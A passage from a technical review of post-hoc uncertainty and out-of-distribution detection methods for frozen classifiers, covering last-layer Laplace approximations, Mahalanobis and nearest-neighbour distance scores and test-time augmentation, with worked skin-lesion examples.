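With a logit of 4 and no variance, the formula gives σ(4), about 0.98. With a variance of 20, the divisor is √8.85, or 2.98, so the logit shrinks to 1.34 and the probability to about 0.79. The standard deviation of the logit is about 4.5, so roughly one in five weight vectors drawn from the Gaussian would give the opposite label.

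For more than two classes, an extended version divides each class's logit by its own factor and then applies softmax:

$$\tau_k = \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}}, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\tau_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau_j}}$$

It ignores correlations between the logits. The alternative is to draw many sets of weights from the Gaussian, compute the softmax for each and average the results.

### Approximating the curvature

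With *K* classes and *m* features, the last layer has *Km* weights and its Hessian has (*Km*)² entries. The three-class skin-lesion network, a ResNet-50, has 2,048 features and therefore 6,144 last-layer weights. Its full Hessian has about 38 million entries, which a computer can easily store and invert. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same architecture has about two million last-layer weights and a Hessian with 4.2 trillion entries, which is much harder to store and invert. The Hessian for all the layers together is far larger still.

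The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix simplifies the Hessian by dropping one of its terms:

$$H_{\text{GGN}} = \sum_n J_n^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^{\top}\big) J_n + \lambda I$$

Here $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, and $p_n$ is now the list of all class probabilities for example *n*. The Gauss-Newton matrix omits the term containing the second derivatives of the logits. Away from a perfect minimum, that term can make the curvature negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. The Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature. For the last layer the simplification is exact, because the logits are linear in that layer's weights and their second derivatives are zero.

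Storage needs a further approximation. In the last layer, the contribution of one example is a Kronecker product, a large matrix made of every entry of $\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^{\top}$ multiplied by every entry of $h_n h_n^{\top}$. Kronecker-factored curvature, known as KFAC, averages the two small matrices separately over the training data and multiplies the averages. This would be exact if the features had no relation to the probabilities. On ImageNet it stores one matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 entries and one of 1,000 × 1,000, about 5 million numbers in all. Call the class matrix *U* and the feature matrix *V*, each with its share of the prior precision added. The logits then have the covariance

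$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = (h^{\top} V^{-1} h)\; U^{-1}$$

so the input affects the variances only through the single number $h^{\top}V^{-1}h$. This number is a squared length of the feature vector, measured in units that are long in directions where the training features were large. A diagonal approximation is simpler still: it keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian and treats all weights as independent.

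### Choosing the prior precision

The weight decay used in training implies a value of λ, but practitioners usually choose a new one after training, sometimes because they don't know the original settings. In the two-feature example this choice has no visible effect on the familiar image and decides the result for the unfamiliar one:

| Prior precision λ | Confidence, familiar image (4, 0) | Confidence, unfamiliar image (4, 4) |
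|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

λ is commonly set by maximising the probability of the correct labels on held-out data. If the held-out images all resemble the familiar one, they provide almost no evidence about which row of the table is right. Kristiadi and colleagues rejected this criterion because it considers only points close to the training data, and used a score that also rewarded uncertain predictions on images of uniform noise. That score depends on the engineer's choice of unfamiliar inputs, so the result may not carry over to other kinds. Lowering λ also reduces confidence on ordinary images. In distinguishing two similar handwritten digits, their tuned estimator cut the average confidence on ordinary test images from 99.9% to 79.4%.

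Daxberger and colleagues' default uses no held-out data. It chooses the λ under which the training data as a whole are most probable, a quantity called the marginal likelihood, which the Laplace approximation also supplies:

$$\log p(D \mid \lambda) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det H$$

where *d* is the number of weights in the distribution. In the two-feature example this is highest at a λ of about 1, which gives the unfamiliar image a confidence of 0.81. The data determine only the first weight, so the method in effect assumes that the undetermined weight would be about as large. That is reasonable as a default, but no training image tests it.

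### Which variants work best

Daxberger and colleagues compared most combinations of these choices on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. For networks already trained, a distribution over the last layer usually performed better than one over all the weights. They attribute this to underfitting, meaning that the all-weight version's predictions are too vague. They also found diagonal approximations significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones.

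One of their detailed comparisons, using a small network on FashionMNIST, gives a more mixed result. The diagonal, Kronecker and full-matrix forms had average log-probabilities of the correct label of −0.302, −0.282 and −0.285 (higher is better), and AUROCs of 0.832, 0.836 and 0.876 for detecting images from other datasets. The Kronecker form was much better than the diagonal on FashionMNIST images but hardly better at detecting images from other datasets, where only the full matrix helped. These networks used the Laplace approximation during training to set λ, so the figures are only indirect evidence about frozen networks. For a network with few classes, the full last-layer matrix needs little storage and seems worth using.

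The last-layer version runs quickly because the probit formula needs only one pass through the network. When Kristiadi and colleagues timed predictions on the CIFAR-10 test set, the plain network took 1.2 seconds and the last-layer version took 1.7. Versions over all layers, using 20 draws of the weights, took 100 seconds in diagonal form and 151 in Kronecker form. Fitting the last-layer distribution took 23 seconds. Daxberger and colleagues report that drawing samples of the logits instead of using the formula adds only about 20% to the running time.

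Laplace improved out-of-distribution (OOD) detection only slightly in tests by Daxberger and colleagues. On images from datasets other than CIFAR-10, the plain network's average confidence was 76.1%. The default Laplace version lowered it to 69.0%, and a variant selected for robustness lowered it to 55.7%. But the AUROC for telling these images from ordinary ones rose only from 92.1% to 92.2% and 92.4%, with a margin of about half a point on each figure. Lower confidence on foreign images does little for detection if confidence on ordinary images falls too. On five real-world shifts, including tissue slides from new hospitals, Laplace was clearly better calibrated than the plain network, but temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number fitted to held-out data, did about as well. The experiments did not test whether Laplace ranks a network's own errors better.

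### Confidence far from the training data

The strongest theoretical argument for a last-layer distribution concerns inputs far outside the training data. Most image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each of them. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as almost any input grows. Their proof has three steps:

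1. Multiply an input *x* by a growing number β. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the point βx eventually enters a region and never leaves it.
2. Within that region the logit of class *k* is $\beta\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The gaps between the logits therefore grow in proportion to β.
3. Softmax depends only on the gaps, so the class with the steepest logit ends up with all the probability.

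The proof requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. If the two logits of a two-class network are 0.5β apart, the leading class has a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 10. After temperature scaling with a divisor of 10, the probability still reaches 0.993, but at β = 100. The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary images, because pixel values have a maximum. It matters for tables of measurements, where a laboratory value in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large.

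Hein and colleagues' own remedy was to train the network to be uncertain on noise, which changes the weights. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to put a ceiling on the confidence of a two-class network. As an input grows, the logit grows in proportion to the length of the feature vector, but so does its standard deviation, and the length cancels in the probit formula. Let $s_{\min}$ be the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine best. Then

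$$\text{confidence} \le \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi s_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

This ceiling can be very close to 1. In the two-feature example, $s_{\min}$ is 0.01 and the ceiling is σ(16), or 0.9999999. Enlarging the unfamiliar image (4, 4) without limit brings its confidence to only 0.81, but enlarging the familiar image (4, 0) raises its confidence to the ceiling. More training data shrinks $s_{\min}$ and raises the ceiling.

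Kristiadi and colleagues tested last-layer Laplace on noise images multiplied by 2,000, using networks trained on several datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average confidence on this noise from 98.7% to 17.4% and separated the noise perfectly from ordinary images. For the MNIST network, the confidence stayed at 99.9% and the AUROC was 9.6%, far worse than chance, while a Kronecker-factored distribution over all layers reached an AUROC of 97.3%. The theory covers only two classes, so it does not settle why last-layer Laplace failed on MNIST, but a plausible cause is that the data determined the weights very precisely. The noise was an easy test because the researchers had tuned λ on noise images. When they used photographs of house numbers (SVHN) instead, last-layer Laplace raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

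Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved under mild conditions that the usual uncertainty measures of a ReLU classifier settle at a fixed level as a single measurement moves away from the training data. These measures include the MSP, the entropy of the probabilities and the disagreement between several networks. The result also covers ensembles and methods that draw several sets of weights from a distribution. Each set of weights makes a classifier whose probabilities eventually stop changing, so their average does too. If eight of ten classifiers end up at one class and two at another, the average probability of the first class stays at 0.8 however far the input moves. If all ten agree, it stays at 1.

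Kristiadi and colleagues' ceiling is compatible with this result, because in both cases confidence tends to a constant that may lie on either side of the alarm threshold. These measures cannot detect an input that lies far from the training data in a direction where all plausible weights agree. The variance of the logit, which is not among the measures Ulmer and Cinà studied, keeps growing as the features grow, so using it directly as a score avoids the saturation.

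Even the raw variance depends only on the features, so it cannot distinguish two inputs that have the same features. It also measures distance from zero rather than from the training data, so an unfamiliar image that barely activates any feature gets a small variance.

### Whether the predictions stay the same

Daxberger and colleagues present the method as a way to add uncertainty without losing predictive performance. For two classes, the predicted label provably stays the same if the cut-off between the classes is 0.5, because the probit formula divides the logit by a positive number and so keeps its sign. Many medical tests use another cut-off, and the label can then change. Suppose a screening network refers every patient whose probability of disease is above 0.2. A patient at 0.1 has a logit of −2.2 and is not referred. If the logit's variance is 20, the formula shrinks the logit to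 −0.74, which raises the probability to 0.32, and the patient is referred.

With three or more classes, the predicted label can change even without a special cut-off. Suppose a photograph has logits of 4 for hives, 3 for shingles and 0 for cellulitis, with variances of 20, 2 and 2. Softmax on the original logits gives hives a probability of 0.72 and shingles 0.27. The extended probit formula shrinks the logits to 1.34, 2.25 and 0, which changes the probabilities to 0.27 for hives and 0.66 for shingles. Bergna and colleagues (2026) measured an accuracy of 97.8% for a plain MNIST network, 97.6% with diagonal Laplace over all weights and 97.9% with a Kronecker-factored last layer. On 10,000 test images, a drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of 20 correct labels, and the number of changed labels may be larger.

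A system that keeps the original label avoids this problem. Its score can be the variance, or the averaged probability of that label. It should not be the largest averaged probability, because that may belong to a different label. In the example, the largest is 0.66, for shingles, but the reported label is hives.

### Networks that stopped short of the minimum

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, but training often stops earlier, when held-out accuracy levels off or the computing budget runs out. The slope *g* at the final weights is then not zero, and the second-order expansion has its minimum at $\hat\theta - H^{-1}g$. A Gaussian that matches the expansion would be centred there, on the weights of a different network. Centring it on the frozen weights preserves the predictions, but the result is no longer the Laplace approximation of the posterior.

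Because $H^{-1}$ multiplies the slope by the variance, the error is largest in high-variance directions, which matter most for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the two-feature example, suppose training stopped before weight decay had removed a leftover weight of 1 on the second feature. No training image uses that feature, so the weight does not affect accuracy on similar images. But it raises the logit of the unfamiliar image (4, 4) from 4 to 8 while the variance stays at about 20, so the confidence rises from 0.79 to 0.94.

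Choosing a new λ after training has a similar effect, since the frozen weights minimise the loss for the old λ. The resulting error is small for weights that the data determine well. In the last layer, unlike in the whole network, the curvature is positive at any weights, so the variance is always positive. Even if its Bayesian interpretation is doubtful, the variance can be used as a score if it ranks errors well on held-out data. Retraining the last layer to its exact minimum would make the theory apply again, but it would also change the validated network.

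### Gaussian-process activations

Gaussian-process activations take their uncertainty from the activation functions and leave the weights and predictions unchanged. In *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2025) first applied them to a network's first layer and tested them only on regression. They set the processes' parameters either from simple statistics of the training data or by gradient descent with the weights fixed. The gradient-descent version beat all the Laplace variants on all three measures for a dataset of taxi trips, but a variational form of Laplace gave the observed values a higher probability on flight delays and song release years.

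The 2026 version extends the method to any layer and to classification. A Gaussian process that used every stored training value would be too slow, so the software compresses the stored values into cluster centres and uses only the 50 nearest for each input. Using fewer points can only increase the variance, so this approximation is conservative. The software then propagates the variance to the output. At a linear layer, it multiplies the variances by the squared weights, assuming the units are independent. At an activation function, it multiplies the variance by the square of the function's slope.

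The predictions stay exactly the same partly because of the second rule. The average of a ReLU over a spread of inputs is higher than the ReLU of the average input, because the negative part becomes zero. The rule leaves out this difference and passes the original mean forward. The guarantee applies to the logits, so averaging the softmax over the logit variances and reporting the largest class could still give a different label, as with Laplace.

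Bergna and colleagues used networks trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images of house numbers. For a ResNet-44, the AUROC was 0.885 for the plain network, 0.895 for last-layer Laplace and 0.931 for Gaussian-process activations. Testing took 0.76, 0.96 and 2.85 seconds, respectively. On MNIST, however, Gaussian-process activations raised the expected calibration error from the plain network's 0.005 to 0.016.

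They also attached the method to Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, and tried to separate Wikipedia passages from other web text. With more than about 1,000 stored points, it did better than the best possible rescaling of the logits. Last-layer Laplace did no better than chance, because its estimate of the curvature was close to zero. The main drawback they name is the memory needed for the stored points. They did not test failure detection, so the evidence for this method, too, is about unfamiliar inputs.

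### Scores from gradients

Laplace needs the training data to compute the curvature, and a hospital that buys a finished network may not have them. Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, study scores that need only the network and the input. The idea is that an unfamiliar input would call for larger changes to the weights. An earlier score, ExGrad, takes the gradient of each class's log-probability with respect to the weights and averages the lengths of these gradients:

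$$\text{ExGrad}(x) = \sum_{k} p_k \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial \theta} \right\rVert$$

Wang and Ji replace $p_k$ with its square root and square the length, so that one very probable class does not dominate the others. They also give more weight to deeper layers and average the gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. They prove that, up to a constant factor, ExGrad is an upper bound on how much the probabilities change on average when small random noise shifts the weights.

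This noise is equally strong in every direction, whereas the Laplace covariance is large only in directions where the data leave the weights undetermined. As a result, ExGrad separates the two images in the two-feature example much less than the Laplace variance does. With two classes and only the last layer's weights, ExGrad reduces to $2p(1-p)\lVert h\rVert$, which is 0.14 for the familiar image and 0.20 for the unfamiliar one, a ratio of 1.4. The Laplace variances differ by a factor of more than 100. In the last layer, the ExGrad score depends only on the probabilities and the length of the feature vector, though gradients from deeper layers may contain more information.

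Wang and Ji justify the uniform noise with a theorem for unlimited training data. Their bound on the error for finite data is small only if the number of examples far exceeds the square of the number of weights. For a ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, that means far more than 600 trillion examples. They acknowledge that earlier gradient scores often failed to beat simple measures of how spread out the softmax probabilities are, but they report better results for their own version on OOD detection, calibration and choosing new training examples.

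### Methods that alter the network

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) also fits a Gaussian to the weights, but it does so by training the network further. Daxberger and colleagues count it as post-hoc because it can start from a trained network. In their experiments, they trained for 40 more passes over the data, saved the weights after each pass and fitted the Gaussian to the saved copies. The Gaussian is therefore centred on the average of those copies, not on the validated weights. Predicting with 30 draws from it took more than ten times as long as predicting with the plain network.

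SWAG also has to recompute the network's batch normalisation statistics for every set of weights it draws. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a stored mean from each unit's input and divides the result by a stored standard deviation. Both are computed from the training data and are valid only for the weights used to compute them.

Some methods leave the learned weights alone and update only these stored numbers, for example to adapt a network to a new scanner. For a unit with weights *w*, bias *b* and inputs *u*, the layer computes

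$$\frac{w \cdot u + b - m}{s} = \frac{w}{s}\cdot u + \frac{b-m}{s}$$

Changing *m* or *s* therefore has the same effect as changing the unit's weights and bias. A network with adapted normalisation layers is a new network for validation, even if every learned weight is the same.

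## Measuring distance from the training data in feature space

Distance methods score a new input by how far its features lie from those of the training inputs, whereas the variance in last-layer Laplace measures how far the input's features lie from zero. An engineer first records the training features by running the training inputs through the frozen network once.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of how much the data vary along it. Their method has three steps:

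1. Average the features of the training examples in each class *c* to get a class mean, $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from each example's features the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. Every class shares this matrix.
3. For a new input with features *h*, compute the squared distance to each class mean. The confidence score is the smallest of these with a minus sign.

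$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}(h_n-\mu_{y_n})(h_n-\mu_{y_n})^{\top}, \qquad d_c = (h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c), \qquad g(x) = -\min_c d_c$$

Suppose a skin-lesion network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the mean for hives is (0, 0). Photographs at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from that mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. If the features of hives photographs follow a Gaussian, 61% of hives photographs have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first photograph, and about 1 in 3,000 have a larger one than the second.

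The argument for assuming Gaussian features comes from the softmax function. If every class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too, but a softmax layer can be applied to features with any distribution. They supported the assumption by labelling images by the nearest class mean, which matched the accuracy of the original classifier. This shows that the means are in sensible places, but it is little evidence about the edges of each class, where the threshold lies. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on a network's features, and every class failed it.

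Lee and colleagues (2018) also proposed two optional additions. The first works out which way to change each pixel to raise the Mahalanobis score, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction, and scores the altered image. The aim is to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. The second computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum.

They tested the additions on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with the SVHN house numbers as the unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the MSP rejected 32.5% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis score rejected 54.5%. Altering the input alone raised the Mahalanobis score's rate to 92.3%, combining layers alone raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%.

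### Familiar inputs with wrong labels

All of those figures concern unfamiliar images. For failure detection, the main weakness of a distance score is that it can miss errors on familiar inputs. Adding a second class to the two-feature example shows this. Suppose the mean for shingles is at (4, 0), both diseases are equally common, and the network outputs the true class probabilities.

The photograph at (2, 0) is now halfway between the two means. Its squared distance to each is 1, so its Mahalanobis score is higher than those of about 52% of ordinary photographs. Yet the network's label for it is wrong half the time, more often than for any other photograph. The photograph at (0, 2) has a much lower score, but the network gives hives a probability of 0.88 there, the same as at the hives mean.

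The same thing happens across all the ordinary photographs. The network mislabels 16% of them, and nearly all these errors lie between the two means. The mislabelled photographs are on average closer to the nearest mean than the correctly labelled ones, with a mean squared distance of 1.42 compared with 1.71. The distance score has a failure AUROC of about 0.47, slightly worse than chance, while the MSP reaches 0.80. The uncertainty between the two means is aleatoric because the two diseases overlap in these features.

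### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a different failure, on new classes that resemble the old ones, in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar set. The Mahalanobis distance is a sum of one term per direction in feature space. The 120 directions in which the features varied most separated the two sets. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, which were so numerous that their terms outweighed the useful ones.

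Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and to subtract the squared distance to it, $d_0$:

$$d_c^{\text{rel}} = d_c - d_0$$

Directions in which all classes look the same contribute about equally to both distances, so their contributions cancel. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above the MSP's 80.1%. But the gain depends on the network. For a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned, the relative distance did worse than the plain one, at 93.1% against 94.4%.

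In the two-class example, the Gaussian fitted to all photographs has its mean at (2, 0) and variances of 8 and 0.25:

| Photograph | Squared distance to nearest mean | Relative distance | Network's probability for its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the hives mean | 0 | −0.5 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0), between the classes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2), far out on the second feature | 16 | −0.5 | 0.88 |

The relative distance ranks the ambiguous photograph as the least reliable, so it is the better score for detecting errors on familiar inputs. But it gives the photograph at (0, 2) the same score as the hives mean, because the second feature cancels out. If that photograph shows a disease absent from the training data, the relative distance will not flag it.

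Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that nobody can choose the right feature-space directions in advance. On four ImageNet networks, keeping only the directions that best revealed a particular set of outliers raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions requires having the outliers, and with one of the transformers, the best directions for one outlier set worsened detection of the others.

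A distance score can miss new classes even with the best choice of directions, because it cannot recover a difference that the frozen network's features do not contain. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Researchers call the extreme form of this overlap feature collapse, and some training methods try to prevent it.

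### Nearest neighbours and kernels

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption. They divide each feature vector by its length, store the vectors of all the training images, and score a new image by the distance from its vector to the *k*-th closest stored vector, with *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10. They set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of familiar images.

They compared the scores on one ResNet-18 and five sets of unfamiliar images, using the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts at that threshold. The rate averaged 57.7% for the MSP, 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 29.2% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis score beat nearest neighbours on three of the five sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on the other two. It accepted 83.5% of a set of scene photographs,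 compared with 47.8% for nearest neighbours.

A photograph halfway between hives and shingles has plenty of close neighbours, so this score misses it too. The neighbours' labels contain the missing information, since about half would be hives and half shingles. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, use those labels through the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted vote in which closer training examples count more:

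$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_n K(h-h_n)\,\mathbb{1}[y_n=c]}{\sum_n K(h-h_n)}$$

Here *K* is the kernel, a bell-shaped function that falls towards zero with distance. For two classes, write η for the estimated probability of the first class and ρ for the density of training features around the input. The method computes two separate uncertainties:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \min(\eta,\,1-\eta), \qquad \text{novelty} = 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\,\eta(1-\eta)}{N\rho}}$$

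*C* is a constant that depends on the kernel. The derivation splits the probability that a label is wrong into two parts. The first is the ambiguity, which is the probability that even the best possible classifier would be wrong at that point. The second comes from estimating η from limited data and is at most twice the error in η. With many examples, that error is roughly Gaussian with the variance under the second root. The average size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which gives the novelty term.

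Halfway between the two diseases, the ambiguity reaches its maximum of 0.5. Where the training examples are 100 times sparser, the novelty term is ten times larger for the same mix of labels. But the formula can miss inputs that are far from the training data. The software uses only the nearest neighbours to save time, and if they all have the same label, η is 0 or 1 and both terms are zero, however far away the neighbours are.

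On CIFAR-100 the vote agreed with the network's own label for 97.5% of images, so the vote should be used only as a score. Kotelevskii and colleagues also tested failure detection, which few papers in this literature do. They used a language model to classify sentences and measured risk against coverage. On a paraphrase dataset the kernel method did about as well as the MSP. On film reviews it was much better when the model had very little training data, but with 1.5% of the data or more, all the methods were close and the kernel method was slightly better than the MSP. They trained their networks with a constraint meant to prevent feature collapse, but they report that the method works without it.

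### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

In the house-number experiment by Lee and colleagues (2018), only the plain score's 54.5% was obtained without tuning on outliers. They chose the size of the pixel change and the layer weights using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from the same house-number dataset used for testing. An engineer who adds an estimator to a working product does not know which outliers will turn up.

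They repeated the tuning with ordinary images and adversarial ones, which are altered to fool the network. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of LSUN scenes that the method rejected fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers it rejected fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, still about twice the MSP's 20.3%. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the layer combination for this reason, citing evidence that such tuning biases a detector towards the outliers it was tuned on.

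Some recent work still trains on the kinds of outliers it is tested on. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, joined the features of an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18, divided them by their length and computed a Mahalanobis distance. Joining the layers avoids the need for layer weights, but the method uses a small additional network to turn the distance and two other scores into a probability, and Ray trained that network on 5,000 house-number images and on random noise. The average AUROC over three test sets (other house-number images, random noise and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes) was 0.948, compared with 0.897 for nearest neighbours and 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks. This average probably overstates how well the method would do on new kinds of outliers, because the additional network had seen two of the three kinds in training.

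Ray trained another version of the network with a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class mean. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC fell to 0.937. Tighter classes therefore do not always improve outlier detection, and high test accuracy does not show that a frozen network's features suit a distance score.

### Results on modern networks

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, ran the largest of these comparisons, on 44 published ImageNet networks and five outlier datasets. They started from the observation that the Mahalanobis score works very well on some networks and badly on others of similar accuracy. On NINCO, a set of objects cleaned of ImageNet classes, the score accepted 31.3% of the outliers with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate one.

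They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the 1,024 features followed the assumed Gaussians, the vectors would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Short vectors got small distances whether or not the image resembled the training data. The Mahalanobis score can therefore have the same defect as the Laplace variance. It often missed images of a single colour, which should be easy to detect.

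Müller and Hein's fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This lowered the false-positive rate on NINCO for SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%, level with the other transformer. The averages over all 44 networks and five datasets were:

| Score | Average false-positive rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% |
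| Mahalanobis | 42.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised features | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 34.9% |

Normalising improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 of the 44 networks, but for one ResNet-50 it raised the false-positive rate from 49.5% to 52.0%. Nearest neighbours did worse than the plain Mahalanobis score here, the reverse of Sun and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10. Even the best method missed about a third of the outliers on average.

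*CORE* (2026) reports that the performance gap between convolutional networks, such as ResNets, and transformers is larger for distance scores than for any other group of methods. It attributes the gap to covariance estimates that become unreliable with many features, and to a few training points being the nearest neighbours of a great many others, which makes unfamiliar inputs look close to the data.

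The Mahalanobis score can detect outliers better than other scores on one network and worse on another. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained five copies each of a spiking transformer and a spiking ResNet, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, to classify land use in satellite images. They used images from another dataset as outliers. On the transformer, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 95.1%, compared with 89.5% for the MSP and 91.5% for last-layer Laplace. On the ResNet, it had 83.4%, compared with 89.0% for the MSP and 89.5% for Laplace.

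Every result on modern networks given here concerns unfamiliar inputs. Broader benchmarks that include ordinary errors give a fuller comparison with the MSP.

### Data, storage and access

A distance score needs the training data, or at least statistics computed from them. The requirements for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with 2,048 features and four bytes per number, are:

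| Score | Training data needed | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Features and labels | 1,000 means and one covariance matrix, about 25 megabytes |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Features and labels | One further mean and matrix, about 42 megabytes in all |
| Nearest neighbours | Features | All training features, about 10 gigabytes |
| Kernel vote | Features and labels | All training features and their labels, slightly more than 10 gigabytes |

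Search speed is rarely an obstacle. Sun and colleagues note that current software can search billions of stored images within milliseconds. Small datasets are a more serious problem for the Mahalanobis score, because the covariance matrix has no inverse unless there are at least as many training examples as features plus classes. A three-class network with 2,048 features therefore needs at least 2,051 training photographs, and many more for a reliable estimate. Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but that constant then sets the distance in every direction the photographs don't cover, much as the prior precision does in the Laplace approximation.

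The estimator also has to read the features inside the network. Altering the input further requires computing a gradient back through the whole network and running the network a second time. A hospital that receives only labels and probabilities from a supplier cannot add any of these scores itself. The supplier could compute the means and the covariance and build the Mahalanobis score into the product without sharing any training images.

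## Running the frozen network several times on altered inputs

A hospital that sees only a network's probabilities can still run the network on altered copies of an image and compare the outputs. Researchers call this test-time augmentation, after data augmentation, which enlarges a small training set by adding altered copies of its images. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose transformations that should leave the right answer unchanged. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) names flipping, cropping, rotating and scaling as the typical ones.
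2. Run the frozen network on the original image and on each transformed copy. If the network outlines organs, undo the transformation on each output so that the outlines line up.
3. Summarise the outputs in one score.

With $p^{(t)}$ as the list of class probabilities from run *t* of *T*, the usual summaries are the mean, its entropy and the disagreement between runs:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p^{(t)}, \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k, \qquad \text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p^{(t)})$$

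Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes. Disagreement between runs is zero when they all give the same probabilities, even if the entropy of those probabilities is high.

### Five runs on one photograph

Suppose the skin-lesion network receives a photograph of hives and four altered copies:

| Run | Hives | Shingles | Cellulitis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | hives |
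| Mirrored | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | hives |
| Rotated by 10 degrees | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | hives |
| Brightened | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | shingles |
| Enlarged by 10% | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | shingles |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.05 | shingles |

The entropy of the mean is 0.85, the average entropy of the runs is 0.79, and the disagreement is 0.06. Three of the five runs, including the original, give the right label, but the mean gives the wrong one because the two wrong runs are more confident.

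The 2018 segmentation paper reports that several earlier studies improved performance by combining predictions on transformed images, for example in classifying skin lesions. Averaging can improve overall performance and still turn many correct labels wrong. An engineer who wants to report the mean should therefore count these negative flips relative to the original run, as one would for a retrained network.

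### Errors that survive every transformation

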